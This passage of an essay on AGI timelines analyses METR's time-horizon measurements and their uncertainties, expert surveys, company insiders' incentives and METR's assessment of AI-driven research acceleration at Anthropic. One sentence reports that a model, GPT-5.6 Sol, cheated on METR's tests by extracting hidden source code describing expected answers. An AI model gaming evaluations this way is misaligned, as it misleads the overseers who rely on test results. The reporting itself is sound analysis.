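where t is the human time for a task. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives

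80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Opus 4.6 could therefore do half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, but a user who wanted it to succeed four times out of five would have to choose tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

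A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. In METR's tests of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each project, so a task that takes them two hours may take an experienced employee much less.

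The estimates are less certain for the best models, because METR had few tasks hard enough for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that 31 of the 228 tasks METR used from January 2026 took eight hours or more, and that people had been timed on only five of those 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If METR had counted only the tasks it keeps private, the estimate would have been about seven hours instead of 12.

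The shape of the curve can also lengthen a model's horizon when the model fails at easy tasks. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. The curve can allow for failures at easy tasks only by sloping more gently, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. A month later, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated for the model depended heavily on how METR treated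 such attempts.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published a new version of its task set with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

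METR's earlier figures show how much the doubling time depends on the years a forecaster includes:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as of January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, which made recent progress look faster.

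METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A logistic curve would match about as well, since it looks exponential until it begins to level off. METR sees no sign of slowing yet, but, as Alexander argued about sigmoids, that does not show when slowing will start. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue for long.

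### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours (log₂(167/12)). Those doublings would take about 14 months at 3.6 months each, or about 27 months at the older rate of seven months each. Counting from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, AI would reach a month-long horizon in about April 2027 or May 2028.

The next table repeats the calculation from other starting points.

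| Starting point for Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, METR's estimate | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 5.3 hours, bottom of the interval | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 66 hours, top of the interval | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 1.2 hours, roughly the 80 percent horizon | 7.1 | 26 months | 50 months |

The upper end of the confidence interval is more than 12 times the lower end, but at the faster rate this shifts the projected date by only about a year. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent delays the date by another year at the faster rate and by almost two years at the slower rate.

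Astra, which came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, allows a rough check. From 12 hours, the horizon would have grown to about 46 hours at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one. METR's update puts models like Astra at about a working week, which is closer to the faster rate. The comparison is rough because the new figure comes from a different set of tasks, and it is not fully independent because Astra's results helped METR calculate the 3.6-month doubling time. However, a LessWrong post on METR's January revision, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had already described growth as about tenfold a year, which is about the same rate.

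The same post gives a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning at first used a small part of the computing power that developers devoted to training. A developer that uses 1 percent of its training computing power for reinforcement learning can use 50 times as much without increasing the total, but one that already uses half can at most double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total does.

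AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that this was already happening there, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each improvement leaves harder ones to find. A constant doubling time requires forces like these to keep cancelling out, and nobody has a theory that predicts they will.

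The tasks must also stay the same in kind as they get longer. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite criterion of success. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A month-long task has to be a single project in which later steps depend on what the worker learned from earlier ones. Such projects are hard to specify completely in advance, and specifying one completely may remove much of what makes a month of ordinary work difficult.

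*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, written by a programmer, argues that AI success on a month-long task depends mostly on whether the result can be checked automatically. If it can, the reviewer has no doubt that some model will succeed half the time within five years. Real software work often can't be checked this way, because people may disagree about what the correct result would be.

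If the extrapolation holds, AI would complete software projects of several weeks on its own, which is one of the signs Sarma and colleagues propose for reassessing long timelines. This still wouldn't establish AGI under most definitions, because a system could complete half of METR's month-long software tasks and be unable to run a small business. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but time horizons differ a great deal between fields, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

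### Whether the steps are equal

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any claim that AI is improving "exponentially", because measures of AI capability lack the equal steps of a thermometer, where going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 21. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher benchmark score is probably better, but denies that the score shows how much better, or whether progress is speeding up.

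This objection also applies to METR's measure, even though hours are equal units, because a two-hour task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a one-hour task. Doubling task length from one week to two may require a very different improvement from doubling it from one minute to two.

A simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of ruining any task in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is 0.99^t, so its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 69 hours. Cutting the hourly risk to 0.5 percent doubles the horizon to 138 hours. Removing the remaining half a percentage point, an equal reduction, makes the horizon infinite. A system that learned to notice and repair its own mistakes could therefore move up METR's chart very suddenly. But if long projects require some ability that short ones don't, such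 as remembering for weeks why an early decision was made, the horizon could stall.

The objection about unequal steps weakens one reason for trusting a constant doubling time, which is that every doubling is the same amount of progress and so should take about as long as the last. It does not refute the extrapolated date, which is only a prediction of when the measured horizon will reach 167 hours.

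Errors in the human times are less of a threat to the trend. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But if every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

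METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates the average time people take on a task. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since people who fail would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Recent models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

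### Naam's comparison with company data

The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) disputes both the level and the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about the use of AI inside their own companies. Faisal reports that Naam puts the horizon for that work, at 80 percent success, at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons are about six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's.

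A result from OpenAI supports the general direction of this comparison. The company reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The ratios of 33 and 41 are harder to interpret because METR did not measure the figures of six and nine hours. Those hours come from forecasters' conversions of the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues built that index by combining results from many benchmarks. An error in the conversion would also make Naam's ratios wrong. Readers raised a version of this objection, and Naam answers it in an addendum.

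The two sides of the comparison may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company's employees know their own code and colleagues. If a newcomer takes five times as long as an employee on the same task, a horizon of nine hours by METR's measure would be less than two hours of an employee's time, and a ratio of 33 would shrink to about 7.

Naam also answers an objection about impossible tasks. METR checks that its tasks make sense, but an employee may ask an AI system for something that nobody could do, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. If 10 percent of requests are impossible, the system must succeed on 89 percent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 percent overall. With the curve for Opus 4.6, that reduces the 80 percent horizon to about a third of its value. If 15 percent are impossible, the horizon falls to a tenth, and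 if more than 20 percent are, no system can have an 80 percent horizon. The horizon at 50 percent success would change much less, so it would be a safer basis for comparison.

These explanations don't close the gap. A factor of 5 for the clocks and 3 for impossible tasks, both guesses, would together explain a ratio of 15, not 33. Even if the whole factor of 33 is real, it would shift a forecast by only five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate, provided it stays constant. Starting from 16 minutes at 80 percent success, reaching a horizon of one working month takes 9.3 doublings. That would be about 33 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or more than five years at seven months per doubling.

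Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, and Faisal reports that by his figures the gap roughly tripled. If that continued, the extrapolated dates for real work would be wrong by a wider margin every year. But four months is a short period, and employees probably give harder tasks to better models, so a company could see a nearly flat success rate while its models were improving quickly. To separate the two effects, it would have to give old and new models the same requests.

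Some critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam could not test this because Anthropic has not published comparable data, and he calls on the company to do so.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A gap between performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work would not be surprising. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can immediately check an answer, as with a program or a formal proof, and benchmark designers favour such tasks for the same reason. Benchmark trends therefore mostly measure progress on the tasks that developers find easiest to train for. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up it found may be smaller where correctness is harder to verify.

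METR had evidence of a difference from its first study, which rated tasks for "messiness", meaning the features that make real work less tidy than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. METR has also found that AI systems score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automated tests do, since code can pass every test and still be too confusing to maintain.

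METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, but the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also included a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. Rating arguments is a reasonable test of judgement, but the score depends on whose ratings count as correct.

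The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated the best model a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

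Epoch AI ran a test closer to an ordinary job by giving six models tasks from its own work, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of combined benchmarks, so a model can lead that index and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

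According to Newsroom America, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Whether the time horizon is a good guide to AGI depends on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones.

The gap could grow even as AI gets better at both kinds of task, if it improves faster at the checkable ones. METR's improved ratings for evaluation design do not rule that out, and neither do the new mathematical proofs, since a computer can check a proof. But if developers find reliable ways to score research plans or management advice, they can train models on those too. Skills that models learn on checkable problems, such as noticing an error and trying another approach, may also carry over to problems that nobody can check.

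Company records could show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, if companies kept the mix of tasks constant. Suppose the benchmark horizon grows tenfold in a year and the horizon for employees' tasks grows 3.3 times, which is one doubling every seven months. A ratio of 33 between the two would then become 100. If both grew tenfold, the ratio would stay at 33, and real work would follow the benchmarks about a year and a half later. A falling ratio would be strong evidence that skills were carrying over to real work.

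For work with no obvious answer, the most direct evidence would be how much of it people use without redoing it. METR could repeat its evaluation-design task with each new generation of models, using the same researchers as judges and not telling them which designs came from people. Critics who say that AI lacks judgement would have to explain the trend if METR's staff adopted none of the models' designs in 2026, a few in 2027 and half in 2028. If the number adopted stayed at zero while the time horizon on checkable tasks passed a month and then a year, the horizon would no longer be informative about general intelligence.

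## What AI researchers and company insiders say

Trend lines cannot show how far progress on checkable tasks will carry over to other intellectual work, so forecasters also rely on people who know the field. Thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about AGI. Employees of the leading companies, who have seen evidence that outsiders have not, have often predicted that it will arrive much sooner.

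### The 76 percent

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of their field, together with a survey of the society's wider community. In the survey's best-known result, described in Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

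Journalists often cite the figure against people who think AGI is near. Landymore's headline called the industry's approach a "dead end", and Gizmodo's headline was *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. In *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP, Barfield (2025) contrasted the survey with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AGI "could come as early as 2026".

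But the question did not mention a date. Imagine a respondent who gives scaling a 20 percent chance of producing AGI, and therefore answers "unlikely". If scaling can work, this person expects AGI within ten years with a probability of 70 percent. If it can't, there is still a 25 percent chance that someone will find another method and build AGI with it in that time. The overall probability of AGI within ten years is

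0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 34 percent.

A second respondent might agree about scaling but give other methods only a 2 percent chance, for a total of about 16 percent. Both respondents belong to the 76 percent, and the survey results don't distinguish between them.

The wording also grouped people who expected one more useful idea with people who thought the whole approach was misguided. Hassabis would presumably have answered "unlikely" in January 2026, when he thought AGI needed one or two breakthroughs, yet he gave it an even chance of arriving within the decade. The report's own chapter on robots similarly leaves open whether current techniques can train a robot that copes with the real world, but finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building one that matches people.

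The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19 percent worked in corporate research and a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI. If the share who chose AGI was between those two, the 76 percent would represent about 110 to 200 people.

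Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work on explicit facts and rules, as the General Problem Solver did. People with that view would naturally doubt that larger neural networks could reach AGI. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are some evidence against this view, although the proof checker Lean is itself a symbolic system.

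### Tasks and occupations

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI journals and conferences during the previous year. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The survey asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

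| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10 percent chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50 percent chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Year with a 50 percent chance in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date given for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had a similar gap.

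Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led people to give later dates. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have estimated when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instructions.

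A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

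Even the combined date of 2047 is not a typical researcher's opinion. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability of AGI rises over time, and then averaged the curves. Suppose half the researchers were certain that AGI would arrive by 2035 and the other half that it would arrive after 2100. The average would be 50 percent from 2035 to 2100, although nobody expected AGI to arrive in those years. The real answers were less extreme, but they varied widely.

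An advocate can therefore correctly quote 2047 and a critic 2116 from the same survey. Changes between surveys are more informative, because any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. The predicted date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Researchers had clearly changed their minds, but that doesn't show that the new date was right.

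### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

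The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation that is not mainly physical. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

LEAP asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters. LEAP then asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

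News reports could easily leave out that assumption. If one person held all the experts' median views, the chance of AGI would be 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and it would reach 50 percent in about 2057. However, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as an ordinary professional would probably come earlier than one that met LEAP's definition, and the panel's date does not show how much earlier.

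To measure how opinion had changed since the summer of 2025, LEAP asked panellists in both rounds to estimate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent.

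This was a modest change. About three-quarters of those 264 people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15 percent moved up and 11 percent moved down by more than a point. The change also concerns AI's importance, and someone can raise their estimate of that without expecting AGI any sooner. The panel gave these answers months before Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they may already be out of date. The panel's median forecasts for METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, but on 8 May, before the round had closed, METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

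### What insiders know and what they gain

Most survey respondents learn about new models when everyone else does. Company staff can test a model months before its release, and they know how much computing power it took to train and which experiments failed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. It lists some of the private evidence behind the report, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the company's models.

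People with access to evidence can still reason poorly from it. METR (2026) concluded in May that the same risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Employees who use a model every day may still misjudge how much faster it makes them.

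Insiders also have something to gain. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings serve this purpose, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes the public dependent on that company.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, develops this suspicion into a theory. Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" involves promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such promises now, so attention and investment can continue for much longer. A company can also change what it is promising without appearing to fail, which would be harder if it had promised something specific, such as a new kind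 of insulin. Belsunces Gonçalves gives a central role to venture capital, which funds companies that have no immediate profits but might grow enormously, and notes that Altman is himself a venture capitalist.

The theory suits vague promises better than dated ones. A prediction of AGI within three years can be checked in three years if AGI is defined. The theory fits well when there is no definition, as with the claims about Astra. At most, it gives outsiders a reason to ignore company announcements. It cannot show that AGI is far away, because Belsunces Gonçalves takes the claim that AGI is technically infeasible from Landgrebe and Smith, among others, and their arguments have serious gaps.

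Companies can also gain by understating progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate of slightly less than a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

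Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company has a reason to report rapid progress if it wants to attract investors, but it also has a reason to report that it is still below a threshold it has promised to watch for.

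### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reached these views during the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's own use of AI. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

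METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

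When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life", and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

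If the new pace lasts, someone who thought AGI was ten years away at the old pace would now expect it in five. At 1.3 times the old pace it would take 7.7 years, and at three times, 3.3 years. But METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks. If half of the remaining progress were in open-ended work that had not sped up, doubling the pace of the other half would reduce the ten years only to seven and a half.

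### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment before METR published it. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

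A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

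An outsider can learn something from a reliable author's conclusion even if the evidence for it is secret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Suppose also that METR would have an 80 percent chance of reporting a doubling if it had happened, and a 20 percent chance if it hadn't, because METR might misread the data or Anthropic might show it a misleading selection. A report of a doubling would then raise the person's estimate from 40 to about 73 percent. If METR published all its evidence and critics found no mistake, a false report would be much less likely. If the chance of one were 5 percent instead of 20, the estimate would rise to about 91 percent.

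The reliability of the 0.2 figure depends on how independent METR is. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment, and METR had publicly criticised the company's risk reports. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic controlled part of the inquiry, and before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

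Anthropic's agreement with the findings adds little, because the company has reasons both to exaggerate its progress and to play it down. The redactions are also weak evidence, because companies hide routine technical details from competitors as well as important discoveries.

Outsiders can try to estimate the acceleration from public figures instead. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's published figure for how much code it produces to model how much faster its research had become. A reader of his post explained why the amount of code is an uncertain guide. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, they could only spend the saved time on the other work, so their output could at most double. If the amount of code more than doubled, AI would have to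 be speeding up the other work too, the proportions would have to have changed, or some of the code would have to be of little use. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Outsiders will also be able to check this by testing Anthropic's future public models. If the company's research has doubled in speed, those models should keep improving at about the new rate. That would support METR's estimate of the pace, but not its estimate of how much AI contributed.

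### When disagreement is evidence

Company leaders tend to give earlier dates for general AI than academics do. They may know more, or they may have a stronger commercial motive to predict it soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested a third explanation to AFP: people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies developing them.

This could produce a large difference of opinion even if nobody had inside knowledge. Suppose half of 100 researchers expect AGI soon. If 40 of the 50 optimists and only 10 of the 50 sceptics join companies, and the rest work in universities, 80 percent of company researchers will expect AGI soon, compared with 20 percent of university researchers. Each group would then be nearly unanimous because of where people chose to work. The same effect weakens the AAAI result, since two-thirds of the respondents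 worked mainly in universities.

An outsider can learn almost nothing about AGI from disagreement that comes only from definitions or wording. If one side has seen evidence that the other has not, its opinion deserves extra weight, after allowing for its interests. The insiders' view is more credible if outsiders who gain access move towards it, as METR's staff did to some extent when they broadly confirmed that Anthropic's research had accelerated.

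Disagreement is most informative among people who have seen the same evidence and mean the same thing, because decisive evidence would lead most of them to agree, as measurements of the reproduction factor did for the physicists in Chicago. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it. Brinsa's summary attributes the central estimate to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. The redacted material is therefore unlikely to contain a clear demonstration that AI can now do AI research by itself, and people who have not seen it have no good reason to assume that it does.

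## How forecasts by advocates and critics have turned out

Outsiders cannot see a company's private evidence, but they can check how well the people who interpret it have predicted before. Critics often sum up that history with the joke that AGI is twenty years away and always has been. If the joke were accurate, a listener would learn nothing from a new forecast of AGI within twenty years.

### Simon, Minsky and how many agreed with them

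Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the General Problem Solver, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Muehlhauser, who read many of the early predictions in their original context, thinks later writers exaggerate some of them. He points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving. But this weakens the prediction less than he suggests, because people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines can also do. Simon was still saying that machines would be able to do all of this work by 1980.

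Muehlhauser has better grounds for doubting a quotation attributed to Minsky in *Life* magazine in 1970, which predicted that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied saying this. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot was fit to explore the moon for months, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation is still widely repeated, but it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

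Most early papers on AI gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The earliest known survey, from 1972, suggests that Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The largest group therefore expected it after 2022, and their forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

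Researchers did not keep announcing every decade that AGI was near. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn that expectations were too high.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

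The most cited study of the joke is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance.

The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The joke therefore describes the most popular answer, though almost two-thirds of the forecasters gave a different one. The data gave less support to a related joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

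Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and amateurs made indistinguishable predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not identify which forecasters were experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how a forecaster reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Several people, including Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

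Armstrong then regrouped the predictions, using an edited version of the data:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though the numbers are small. As with company staff, the first row may reflect the kind of people who chose the career more than what they learned in it. Even if experts and amateurs had given the same dates, that would not have shown they were equally accurate, since nobody yet knew the right date.

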